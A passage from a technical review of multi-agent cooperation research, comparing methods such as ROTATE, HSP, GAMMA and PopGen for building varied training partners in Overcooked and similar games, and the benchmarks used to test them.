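The methods so far make partners incompatible with each other, but a cooperator may already know how to play with all of them. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, instead look for partners that the current cooperator handles badly. They measure this by cooperative regret, which for cooperator C and partner P is

J(BR(P), P) − J(C, P)

where BR(P) is a best response to P. The regret is high when someone could do well with this partner but the cooperator does not. ROTATE alternates between training a new partner to increase the cooperator's regret and training the cooperator to reduce it.

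For example, a cooperator that always carries onions has no regret with cook 2 from pair A and 200 points of regret with cook 2 from pair C. Once it learns to serve when needed, it no longer has regret with cook 2 from C, so the next partner has to expose a different weakness. Another partner like B would add little at any stage.

Plain regret also rewards sabotage. A partner could cook normally with its best response and stop work in any state that only the cooperator causes. Wang and colleagues therefore add a reward for competence, meaning that some teammate could still do well with the partner from the current state. If V is the score that a best response would earn from a given state onwards, each new partner maximises

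2 × (average regret) + λ₁ × (average V in states reached with the cooperator) + λ₂ × (average V in states reached with the best response)

The average regret also covers both kinds of state, so the partner has to be hard for the cooperator to work with even in states that normally arise when the partner plays with its best response. This makes handshakes less useful, because a completed handshake no longer gives the partner a reason to cooperate with everybody.

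Under this definition, a partner can score low with the cooperator without sabotaging the game. If the partner remains competent, a low score means that it follows a convention the cooperator has not learned. Cook 2 from pair C counts as competent because a teammate who took over the serving could earn points from almost any state, while a cook who permanently blocks the plate dispenser does not.

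Wang and colleagues prove that larger competence weights guarantee more competent partners. When both weights are 1, a partner's average competence is at least halfway between the worst average score any partner could cause the cooperator to get and the highest average competence any partner could achieve. But the guarantee applies to an average over states, so a partner could still be impossible to work with in a few of them.

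The researchers tested the idea in a five-round game in which matching choices earn 1 point and a sabotage action loses 1 point and ends the game. Partners trained with plain regret were almost certain to choose sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible states. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it in any state.

ROTATE also keeps all its earlier partners and continues to train the cooperator with them. Without this collection, the cooperator did worse in five of six tasks, probably because it forgot how to play with earlier partners. ROTATE picks partners from the collection at random rather than favouring the hardest, because no cooperator can do well with every partner. For instance, if two players must grab different objects at the same moment, one partner may always take the first object and another the second. A cooperator can't be ready for both, so extra practice with the harder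 one would be wasted.

When tested with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task, ROTATE's cooperator had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. CoMeDi was the strongest earlier method overall. The most cooperative training partners were not always the most useful. Cooperators did best with moderate competence weights in Counter Circuit, while higher weights kept improving scores in a foraging game.

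Regret is only as accurate as the estimate of the best response. *JaxAHT* (2026), a paper on a software library for this kind of research, reports that training a new agent from scratch with a single partner often underestimates the best achievable score. BRDiv and ROTATE both depend on such estimates. If the estimate is too low, a partner with an unusual but workable convention can look incompetent, and training may steer away from it.

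### Cutting the cost with world models

Cross-play minimisation takes a lot of computation when the population is large, because each new partner has to play with all the earlier ones. With eight partners in the population, LIPO collects eight batches of episodes at each training step and CoMeDi collects nine.

Loo and colleagues reduce this to a single batch with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the game will respond to the players' actions. Most training then takes place in simulated episodes. Their method, XPM-WM, trains the world model along with the first partner and reuses it for the rest. In Counter Circuit, the first partner took 80 million steps in the real game and each later one only 4 million. *JaxAHT* instead speeds up the computation itself. Its version of BRDiv finished a test run in under two minutes, while an earlier implementation took 44.

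A simulator can also replace mixed-play. Loo and colleagues start simulated self-play from states that arose in cross-play, so the new partner has to keep cooperating from all of them. They tested this with an exact simulator in a game where two agents must meet at one of four landmarks. Agents could easily sabotage an episode by leaving the playing area, which ended it. In populations of eight, agents left in 59% of cross-play episodes with LIPO, 9% with CoMeDi and 1% with the new method.

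All of CoMeDi's early exits came from its last two agents, and the eighth left early in 57% of its episodes. With four landmarks, there are only four conventions, so these agents probably had no new one to find. If a method keeps penalising compatibility after no new conventions remain, it encourages agents to fail in some other way. The researcher therefore has to guess how many conventions a game has before choosing the population size.

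In the five standard Overcooked kitchens, Loo and colleagues' partners had by far the largest gap between self-play and cross-play. The table gives the average number of dishes served:

| Method | Partners in self-play | Partners in cross-play | Cooperator with held-out partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 8.95 | 1.32 | 5.66 |
| CoMeDi | 9.35 | 2.80 | 5.11 |
| XPM-WM | 12.36 | 0.42 | 5.80 |

Loo and colleagues interpret the large gap between self-play and cross-play scores as evidence of diversity. But their partners also averaged 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play in Cramped Room, where Lauffer and colleagues' rational partners were fully compatible. The low cross-play score there may well reflect sabotage or brittleness. The landmark test doesn't rule this out, because it used an exact simulator rather than a learned world model.

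The larger gap also barely improved the cooperator. XPM-WM's cooperator served only 0.14 more dishes than LIPO's, and that lead came entirely from held-out partners that XPM-WM had produced. With partners from the other two methods, XPM-WM's cooperator served fewer dishes than LIPO's.

Forty people then played with all three cooperators and scored about the same with each. Scores with XPM-WM's cooperator varied less than scores with the other two based on how often a person fetched plates, but more based on how often that person picked up onions.

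## Can different strategies be specified through rewards, human play or language?

Cross-play minimisation relies on training to discover which conventions a game allows, with no way to check whether a stranger would ever follow them. Researchers can instead decide in advance how partners should differ, by giving them different rewards, training them to imitate different people, or having them follow strategies described in words.

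### Partners with hidden preferences

Ordinary self-play partners all try to earn the game's reward, so a population of them doesn't represent people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* demonstrates this in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where a soup needs either three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra steps, so onion soup is the better strategy, and every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook only onion soup. Training had worked, but it produced no partner that behaved like a person who prefers tomatoes.

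The paper's method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each partner its own reward:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Each φ records whether a particular event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, happens at that step. The weights w are random. The partner learns to maximise this hidden reward while its teammate learns to maximise the game's reward, so the teammate has to work around the partner's preferences.

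The HSP paper proves that for any partner that doesn't adapt, some hidden reward makes its policy part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weak because a reward of zero everywhere does this for every policy. In practice, the list of events limits which partners HSP can produce. A cook who circles the kitchen clockwise can trigger the same events as one who goes anticlockwise, so no choice of weights would reward one more than the other.

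Different reward weights also often lead to the same policy, so random rewards produce duplicates just as random seeds do. HSP therefore counts the events in each partner's games and repeatedly adds the partner whose counts differ most from those of the partners already chosen. Half of the final population of 36 were selected this way, and the other half are MEP partners trained on the game's reward. Keeping the duplicates increased the population to 54 but lowered scores with a model of human play in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

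The researchers tested the cooperators with scripted partners that were not in the training population:

| Scripted partner | Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads tomatoes | Distant Tomato | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
| Loads tomatoes and serves | Distant Tomato | 178 | 180 | 165 | 235 |
| Only loads tomatoes | Many Orders | 283 | 226 | 259 | 318 |
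| Leaves onions on counters | Counter Circuit | 64 | 89 | 82 | 108 |
| Leaves onions on counters | Coordination Ring | 109 | 124 | 117 | 121 |

HSP had its largest lead when the partner had a preference that the other populations lacked. When paired with models of human play in onion-only kitchens, HSP did about as well as MEP in two of three layouts and slightly better in the third.

Sixty volunteers, split between five kitchens, then played with the agents. In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent added an average of 1.41 tomatoes to pots that already contained some, which the other agents never did. It also spoiled fewer tomato soups with the wrong ingredient. When people preferred onions, it scored about as well as the others. HSP therefore learned to help with a second strategy without doing much worse at the first, but only because a designer had listed events that distinguish tomatoes from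 onions.

### Different rewards for the same goal

Partners may share a goal but have learned from different intermediate rewards. In experiments by Teiletche and colleagues, rewards for subtasks probably led every self-play run to the same unfinished strategy, so varying those rewards might produce different strategies. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* varies such rewards in three Overcooked kitchens. It uses six weights, each between 0 and 10, for events such as putting an ingredient in a pot and for being near useful objects.

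The method chooses ten sets of weights and trains a TrajeDi population with each. The ten resulting best responses then vote on every action. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the weights: at random, spread evenly over the range, suggested by a language model, or predicted to score well by a small neural network. They tested the agents with partners that had trained by ordinary methods with random intermediate rewards. The scores count only the game's main reward:

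| Training | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TrajeDi population | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten TrajeDi populations with the same weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten with random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten with weights from a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten with evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten with weights predicted to score well | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

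Combining ten populations helped a lot even when all ten used the same weights. Varying the weights raised scores by a further 27% to 119%. HSP scored only 14.8 to 26.8, but it used a single agent rather than a vote among ten.

More varied weights did not always work better. The weights predicted to score well covered an average of 63% of the possible range, compared with 97% for the evenly spread ones, yet the two methods scored about the same. Choosing rewards that produce competent agents may have mattered as much as varying the rewards. The study measured the variety of the weights but not of the resulting behaviour, so the gains could come from new conventions, greater skill or practice in more states.

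### Learning partners from recorded play

Recorded games can supply differences that no designer has listed. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, introduced GAMMA, which learns to imitate many players with one model and then uses it to generate new partners. The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses one player's behaviour in an episode into 16 numbers, called z. The decoder predicts that player's next action from z and the episode so far. Training maximises

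E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history)] − β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the actions aₜ. The second keeps the encoder's output for trajectory τ, written q(z | τ), close to a standard normal distribution, and β sets how strongly. To create a new partner, the program draws z from the normal distribution, and the decoder then chooses the partner's actions. The cooperator plays with a new partner generated this way in every episode.

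The recordings can come from simulated agents or from people. Simulated agents can provide 100,000 episodes, but the human data for the standard kitchens contain only 12 to 17 games per kitchen. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested GAMMA-HA, which combines both sources. It first learns from MEP agents, then adjusts its decoder to the human games and draws z near the average value for human players.

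They recruited 80 people online to play 60-second games in two kitchens. One was Counter Circuit, and the other, Multi-strategy Counter, was a version of it with both onions and tomatoes. The table shows the average team scores of cooperators trained directly with each kind of partner and of those trained with GAMMA's imitations:

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: GAMMA | Multi-strategy: direct | Multi-strategy: GAMMA |
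|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human games (GAMMA-HA) | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the average in seven of eight direct comparisons, though the gain with MEP partners in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). GAMMA-HA had the highest average in both kitchens, but its lead over an agent trained with an ordinary model of human play was not significant in Multi-strategy Counter (p = 0.43).

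GAMMA roughly doubled the score with Fictitious Co-Play partners, even though it learned only from recordings of those same agents. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to blend and recombine strategies. Another possible reason is that the recordings paired agents with one another, including agents from different runs, so the model's partners may have exposed the cooperator to more unfamiliar states without adding any new conventions.

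The researchers also mapped the values of z and found that GAMMA's partners covered more of the map than the original agents. But z contains whatever helps predict a player's actions, which can include routes and hesitation as well as jobs, so the wider coverage could reflect either low-level or strategic differences.

### The missing tomato cooks

In Multi-strategy Counter, the partners in the CoMeDi population cooked onions and never used tomatoes. GAMMA's model blended these partners' strategies and learned no tomato strategies either, a problem Liang and colleagues describe as "garbage in, garbage out". The cooperators trained with the population and with the model both did badly with people.

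CoMeDi is supposed to find incompatible strategies, such as cooking onion soup and cooking tomato soup. But an onion cook and a tomato cook working together can fill the pots with mixed ingredients, which neither can recover from. CoMeDi's safeguard against sabotage, mixed-play, requires a new partner to score well from states that it and an earlier partner have created together. Even a good tomato cook would do badly from those states, so mixed-play probably discouraged cooking tomato soup, although it is a genuine convention.

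Human recordings avoid this problem if the people in them make tomato soup, and they also show which conventions are common. This may be why an ordinary model of human play was so useful in Multi-strategy Counter, where it led to a higher score than direct training with any of the simulated populations. Still, a small collection of games can miss conventions too. Liang and colleagues warn that their limited human data may have forced people in the study to adapt to strategies the agents already knew. Participants' scores did improve over successive games, and about half the participants described themselves as new to Overcooked.

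### Strategies described in words

Language models can suggest strategies that are missing from both trained populations and recorded play. *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SemDiv. In each round, a language model describes a new way of coordinating and translates it into a reward function, which reinforcement learning uses to train a teammate. SemDiv checks that the teammate's behaviour is meaningful, new and consistent with the description before training agents to cooperate with the teammate.

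SemDiv trains specialised policies for different teammates, and a language model chooses the most suitable one for an unfamiliar teammate. This could avoid the fixed compromise that a single policy may learn. Li and colleagues argue that random seeds, diversity bonuses and penalties for compatibility often fail to produce meaningful strategies. They tested SemDiv in four environments, with five unfamiliar teammates in each, and report that it found behaviours the other methods did not find.

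PopGen, by Teiletche and colleagues, has the language model write the partner's policy directly as computer code, which avoids training a separate agent for each description. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the game and suggests about twice as many behaviours as needed, with a probability for each. Asking for probabilities encourages it to include less typical answers.
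2. A second request combines the suggestions into a smaller set of the best ones.
3. For each description, the model writes a Python function that chooses the partner's actions.
4. The program runs this partner with a fixed scripted teammate from several starting positions. The model that wrote the code then looks at the states and screenshots and judges whether each episode matches the description.
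5. If too few episodes match, a second model explains what went wrong and the program tries again. If no version is good enough, it keeps the best one.

To measure the variety of K descriptions, PopGen converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. With every embedding e scaled to length 1, the diversity score is

D = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ √(2(1 − eᵢ · eⱼ))

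where the sum covers every pair of descriptions. This is the average distance between embeddings. It is 0 if they are all identical, while two perpendicular embeddings are 1.41 apart.

Nonsense could score highly on this measure, so the researchers also had a language model rate each behaviour for realism, relevance and specificity, for up to 15 points in total. PopGen's sets of 30 behaviours scored 0.728 for diversity and 12.74 for quality. Asking for each behaviour independently gave higher quality (14.45) but much lower diversity (0.446). PopGen's sets were 30% more diverse than those produced with SemDiv's prompting method, but their quality was 6% lower.

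This measure isn't affected by small movements that the descriptions don't mention. But it compares the meanings of the descriptions, not the responses that the partners require. "Walks around the top of the island" and "walks around the bottom" differ in meaning even if the same teammate suits both. "Swerves left" and "swerves right" may have similar embeddings although they call for opposite responses.

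### Does the partner follow its description?

Teiletche and colleagues gave the same descriptions of partner behavior to two methods. One writes code, and the other, like SemDiv, writes reward functions for training a partner. They define adherence as the share of episodes in which the judging model finds that a partner behaved as described. Average adherence from new starting positions was 0.66 for code and 0.43 for reward functions.

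The gap was largest in a foraging game (0.61 to 0.13), smaller in Overcooked (0.63 to 0.41) and smallest in a predator-prey game (0.74 to 0.71). One difficulty with reward functions is that an agent can earn the reward without behaving as intended. Writing code also took only about 8 seconds per partner, instead of 48 minutes.

Even with code, about one episode in three did not match its description. Repeated attempts raised adherence to 0.80 in the starting positions used for feedback, but only from 0.57 to 0.66 in new ones, so some of the corrections did not carry over. The same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the code and judged the result, so if it misinterpreted a description, it could write code for the wrong behaviour and then judge it correct.

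Cooperators trained with the coded partners scored higher with held-out partners in all four games. The descriptions were the same, so the advantage must have come from how well the partners carried them out. Code may have produced a wider range of actual strategies, or just more competent partners.

### PopGen in four games

The main comparison used the meeting game with four landmarks, the foraging and predator-prey games, and Overcooked in one large room. In the foraging game, some food is too heavy for one agent to collect. In the predator-prey game, an agent can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points or a stag with its partner for 2. Most methods built populations of four partners, while Fictitious Co-Play had 12 because it kept three checkpoints from each of four runs.

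The researchers wrote four scripted test partners for each game without using a language model, and did not show them to PopGen. The table gives the average team reward with these partners and the standard deviation over five runs:

| Cooperator trained with | Meeting | Foraging | Predator-prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 ± 0.56 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 1.59 ± 0.08 | 120.9 ± 59.3 |
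| CoMeDi | 1.56 ± 0.39 | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 86.3 ± 31.5 |
| MEP | 1.45 ± 0.46 | 0.72 ± 0.14 | 1.30 ± 0.17 | 33.8 ± 37.7 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.93 ± 0.31 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.09 | 40.5 ± 52.2 |
| Self-play | 1.01 ± 0.25 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 1.21 ± 0.12 | 63.4 ± 65.4 |

PopGen had the highest average in every game. Its lead was clearest in predator-prey and fairly consistent in foraging. In the meeting game and Overcooked, the ranges for PopGen and CoMeDi overlapped. The 35-point difference in Overcooked was only slightly larger than its standard error of about 30, so five runs are not enough to show which method is better in that game.

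The scores with each Overcooked partner also vary a great deal:

| Scripted partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 242 |
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |

PopGen's overall lead over CoMeDi comes from the partner that loads onions and starts the pot. CoMeDi's cooperator did much better with both partners that serve. Across the last three partners, CoMeDi averaged 88 points and PopGen 47. The ranking therefore depends on which scripts the researchers chose and on weighting them equally.

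There is better evidence that PopGen's cooperators adjusted to their partners. With the partner that loads onions and starts the pot, they loaded an average of 0.2 onions and served 8.1 soups per episode. With the partner that fetches dishes and serves, they loaded 5.2 onions and served no soups. CoMeDi's cooperators loaded 12.8 onions with the serving partner but served only 1.9 soups with the onion-loading partner.

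These averages may combine cooperators that specialised in different jobs. In Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues also recorded each cooperator's score with its worst partner. PopGen had the highest average of any method, 31.2, but its standard deviation was 44.6, so at least one run must have produced a cooperator that nearly failed with one of the partners.

### Were the other populations good enough?

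Some of the methods compared with PopGen had weak partners. The self-play pairs in Overcooked almost never served soup, so the comparison with self-play can't separate the benefit of more varied partners from the benefit of more competent ones. Fictitious Co-Play used checkpoints from the same kind of training, with four runs where Strouse and colleagues had used 32. Sarkar and colleagues had used eight CoMeDi partners.

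CoMeDi provides a fairer test, because its cooperator scored 313 with its own training partners in Overcooked, while PopGen's scored 212 with its own. With the scripted partners, CoMeDi's score fell by 227 points and PopGen's fell by 91. This suggests that PopGen's training partners were more like the scripted partners than CoMeDi's were, though not necessarily more like people.

### Strategies that are hard to name

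PopGen's test favours strategies that are easy to describe. Teiletche and colleagues give an "onion-to-pot master" as an example of a behaviour a language model might suggest, and one of the scripted partners in their test only loads onions. The model did not see the scripts, but both it and the researchers could divide the kitchen work into the same familiar jobs. The researchers did not test PopGen with people, and they acknowledge that a human study is still needed.

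Language models may be less likely to suggest arbitrary conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents are strongly biased towards coordinating through the meanings of words and labels. If the same bias affects their suggestions, they might propose a cook who prefers tomatoes but overlook a Hanabi player for whom a red hint means "discard your first card". A researcher could ask for such conventions explicitly, but there may be far too many to list.

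Another approach is to study how people differ before choosing what to vary. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025) studied human teams in Steakhouse, a game inspired by Overcooked, and found that they differed in aspects such as how they shared the work. Its method then searches for prompts that make language-model agents vary in the same ways. The designer no longer has to write each strategy but still has to choose the aspects to vary. If those include workload but not the direction in which cooks circle the kitchen, the search does not favor partners that circle in different directions.

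## Do more varied partners produce a better cooperator?

Most methods for building partners assume that a more varied population will produce a cooperator that does better with strangers. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested this directly in a paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). In their test, the population with the widest range of behaviour produced the worst cooperator.

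### Five populations in six kitchens

Hedayatian and colleagues compared five partner populations in six Overcooked kitchens. Four of the populations, each with 36 partners, came from existing methods: Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP, which gives partners hidden preferences.

The researchers built the fifth by quality-diversity search, which looks for good solutions that differ in ways the researcher specifies. They chose the number of onions a team fetched, the number of dishes it fetched and the number of ingredients it put in pots. They divided each count into ten bands, giving 1,000 combinations, and searched for the highest-scoring team for each by randomly changing the agents' networks and swapping members between teams.

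They then trained cooperators with each population, using three random seeds, and tested them with unfamiliar partners. The table shows results averaged over all six kitchens.

| Population | Spread of skill | Spread of subtasks | Points lost after a partner swap | Normalised score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
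| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The spread of subtasks measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much teams differed in the number of times they did each job. The quality-diversity population scored 1.73 higher than HSP, so its spread was more than five times as large.

Hedayatian and colleagues conclude from rank correlations that a population's diversity poorly predicts how well its cooperator will do. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match and −1 if they are opposite. The first column below shows each correlation they report with the cooperator's score with strangers. The other two columns show the same correlations with one population left out.

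| Measure | All five populations | Without quality-diversity | Without HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of skill | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spread of subtasks | −0.4 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Points lost after a partner swap | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With so few populations, a single one can reverse the sign of the correlation. Even the correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence, because two unrelated orderings of five items would match at least that well about 12% of the time.

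Apart from its range of subtasks, the quality-diversity population also differed from the others in that its partners varied much less in skill, because the other populations included checkpoints from different stages of training. Strouse and colleagues' cooperators did much worse without such checkpoints, so this difference alone could explain much of the low score. The search also started from one trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network, so the partners may have kept many of the same habits. Some of the 1,000 combinations are also useless by design, such as those in which the team puts nothing in a pot and so cannot serve soup.

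HSP's high score may be partly due to its training partners resembling the test partners. The test partners came from ZSC-Eval, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who note that HSP builds its training partners in much the same way as they build their test partners. The case against a wide spread of subtasks looks stronger if we leave out HSP, but disappears if we leave out the quality-diversity population.

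The study shows that a wide range of subtasks is not sufficient. It leaves open whether adding such a range to an otherwise identical population would help or harm the cooperator.

### Swapping partners halfway through

The measure that best matched the scores tests whether the cooperator relies on what it has learned about its partner. The cooperator plays the first half of an episode with one training partner and the second half with another. If J(i, i) is its score when partner i stays throughout and J(i, j) its score when partner j takes over, the measure is the average of

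J(i, i) − J(i, j)

A cooperator that has adapted to its first partner should lose points when another partner replaces it. The HSP cooperator lost about 33 points, while the quality-diversity cooperator gained 9. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest that the quality-diversity cooperator may have learned to play the same way with every partner, which would be the fixed compromise Ni and colleagues warn about.

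A good cooperator need not lose anything when its partner is replaced. A cook who sees a full pot and fetches a dish can adjust to a new partner immediately, without remembering the old one. A large loss may mean that the cooperator is slow to adapt, but it may also reflect brittle partners, since the replacement takes over a kitchen in a state it might never have produced itself.

The measure also requires a trained cooperator, so researchers can't use it to choose a population beforehand. Hedayatian and colleagues propose developing a version that doesn't need one, or rewarding the cooperator directly for modelling its partners.

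### Adding one behaviour at a time

Teiletche and colleagues ran a more controlled test of variety. They used PopGen, their method for turning a language model's descriptions into scripted partners, to create populations with one, two, three, four, six or eight different behaviours. Every population had eight partners, so one with two behaviours contained several copies of each. They generated five populations for each number of behaviours and trained one cooperator with each population, for the same length of time and in the same Overcooked kitchen.

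With one or two behaviours, every cooperator failed completely with at least one of the four test partners. With three or more, the average score with the worst partner rose to as much as 39 points. Adding a fourth behaviour raised the average score over all test partners by 34%, but adding more brought little improvement. The diversity of the descriptions rose from 0 with one behaviour to 0.51 with four, and levelled off at about that point.

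The number of partners and the training time stayed the same, so neither can explain the improvement. The partners' competence might explain it, because a larger set of behaviours is more likely to include at least one partner that plays well, and a cooperator can learn little about making soup if none of its partners help make it.

The plateau at four is probably due more to the test than to Overcooked. Two of the four test partners load onions and never serve, and the other two serve and never load onions, so a cooperator that can do both jobs can work with all four. If each new behaviour had an even chance of teaching either job, four behaviours would cover both 88% of the time. A larger population might help more on a test that included cooks who circle in different directions or use different counters.

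Even so, covering both jobs may not be enough. On the same assumption, two behaviours would cover both jobs half the time, so the chance that all five populations of two missed a job would be only 3%. Yet all five produced cooperators that failed with some partner. The language model may have generated one job more often than the other, or the partners may not have followed their descriptions well enough to teach the cooperator the other job. A score of 39 is also still low, since one soup is worth 20 points.

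The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. The quality-diversity search counts a partner that fetches three onions as different from one that fetches seven, although both may need a teammate who serves. The first few PopGen behaviours are more likely to change which job the cooperator has to do.

### Choosing the test partners

Any comparison of populations depends on which unfamiliar partners the cooperators are tested with. ZSC-Eval generates candidate test partners by giving one player extra rewards or penalties for up to three kinds of event. For example, the player might lose 20 points or gain 10 for picking up an onion. The player also keeps some of the game's own reward, to discourage sabotage. Its teammate learns from the game's reward alone and becomes an approximate best response to that player. Wang and colleagues discard any candidate that cannot deliver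 a soup even with this teammate.

The benchmark selects 20 or 30 test partners, including some earlier checkpoints, from up to 194 candidates, choosing those whose best responses differ most. It describes each best response by how often it triggers each kind of event, then looks for the set with the largest determinant, which is smaller when a set contains near-duplicates. This comes close to selecting for strategic differences, and in Coordination Ring it produced more varied best responses than selecting partners by their own behaviour did. But two best responses that circle the kitchen in opposite directions could have identical event counts, so the benchmark may leave out one of two incompatible conventions.

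ZSC-Eval then divides the cooperator's score with each partner by the best response's score with that partner:

J(C, P) / J(BR(P), P)

This prevents a low score with a weak partner from counting against the cooperator. Wang and colleagues then average only the middle half of the scores. Suppose a cooperator scores 0.9 with 16 partners and 0 with four others. Its ordinary average is 0.72, but the average of the middle half is 0.9 because the four failures fall in the discarded bottom quarter. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the interquartile range, but this would miss the failures too because it covers only the middle half. Teiletche and colleagues' worst-partner score would be 0.

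*JaxAHT* uses more varied test partners, including scripted players, agents trained by four different algorithms and, in some games, imitations of human players. This variety makes it less likely that one method will benefit from resembling the whole test set. However, three of the four algorithms (BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi) are also among the methods the benchmark compares.

### Which methods lead?

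Wang and colleagues compared seven methods in nine Overcooked layouts with three population sizes. HSP came first in 13 of the 27 comparisons and MEP in eight, while self-play came last in 22. HSP's lead is hard to interpret because its training partners resemble the test partners, so results with people are a useful check.

Of the 152 people recruited, 145 gave valid results, and each of them played in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, people scored highest with HSP, followed by Fictitious Co-Play and MEP. In Coordination Ring, they scored highest with MEP, followed by Fictitious Co-Play and HSP. COLE, which trains new agents mostly with the partners that existing agents handle worst, came fourth in both kitchens, and self-play came last.

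ZSC-Eval's rankings of these five methods had correlations of 0.9 and 1.0 with the human results. However, any ranking that puts COLE fourth and self-play last would have a correlation of at least 0.6, and 0.8 on average, whatever the order of the top three. The test partners therefore identified the weaker methods reliably, but two kitchens provide little evidence about which of the other three is best. Tests with ordinary self-play partners matched the human results much less closely. In Counter Circuit, they ranked COLE first and had a correlation of only 0.1.

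In a football game with three attackers, the main difference was again between self-play, which scored 0.20, and the other methods. TrajeDi scored 0.81, HSP 0.80, MEP and Fictitious Co-Play both 0.78, and COLE 0.75, with overlapping margins of error. Fictitious Co-Play did about as well as the methods that reward partners for being different, although it has no such reward.

*JaxAHT* reaches a similar result after controlling more carefully for computation. It tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method in each task and gave all the methods for building partners the same number of training steps. The tasks were two versions of a foraging game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. No method led in all five, but ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi did best overall, and each came first in at least one task. COLE was often the weakest, as in ZSC-Eval.

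Changing the settings greatly affected every method's score. The researchers suggest that Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi may have looked worse in earlier studies because those studies controlled less strictly for computation. A new method can easily appear better if its inventors tune it more carefully than its rivals.

*JaxAHT* does not include HSP or MEP, and ZSC-Eval does not include ROTATE or CoMeDi, so neither benchmark can be used to confirm the other's winners. Hedayatian and colleagues reused ZSC-Eval's trained populations and test partners, so their results are not an independent check on it. The most consistent finding is that training with a population of partners beats ordinary self-play. Comparisons between ways of creating variety depend much more on the task and the test partners.

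### Larger populations

Adding more partners has a similar limit. In ZSC-Eval, cooperators generally did better as the population grew from 12 partners to 24 and 36, but the improvement was clear only in kitchens with several recipes, which allow more strategies for a larger population to cover. Fictitious Co-Play did not improve beyond 24 partners, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the method having no way to make the extra partners different.

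Cooperators with more partners also trained for longer, so the number of partners may not explain all the gains. Those with 12 partners trained for 50 million steps, and those with 36 trained for 100 million. Training time per partner still fell by a third, from 4.2 million steps to 2.8 million. Adding partners without extending training would give the cooperator even less time to learn each one's habits.

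Training with more partners helped least when the unfamiliar test partners were skilled. Wang and colleagues divided the test partners by how well they played, and found that every kind of cooperator came closer to the best achievable score with the weaker half. They suspect that existing methods produce too few distinct expert partners. Early checkpoints provide weak partners with little extra computation, but they do not add new expert conventions.

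Memory is another constraint, although Hui and colleagues' shared network eases it. Larger environments may also make it harder to cover enough behaviour in advance. In *JaxAHT*, methods that build the whole population before training the cooperator did notably worse on a 12-by-12 foraging grid than on a 7-by-7 one, while methods that train the two together did about equally well on both grids.

### Recognising a partner's strategy

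A varied population helps little if the cooperator cannot distinguish between partners. *JaxAHT* compares an ordinary cooperator with two that also learn to summarise their partner's behaviour from the game so far. All three have memory, so even the ordinary one can learn to recognise partners if this improves its score.

The extra training made almost no difference in the foraging games and markedly lowered scores in the small version of Hanabi. In Overcooked, one of the two methods, MeLIBA, did substantially better than the ordinary cooperator, whether the training partners came from Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi. The researchers think this is because Overcooked partners take different jobs, so the best response changes sharply from one partner to another. When the best response changes less, learning to describe the partner may interfere with learning to play.

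Ni and colleagues approach the same problem by creating partners with random extra rewards and grouping them by how well they play together. Partners that need similar responses should then fall into the same group, so the cooperator has fewer kinds of partner to tell apart. Grouping also prevents a common strategy from looking like many different ones.

### Following and leading

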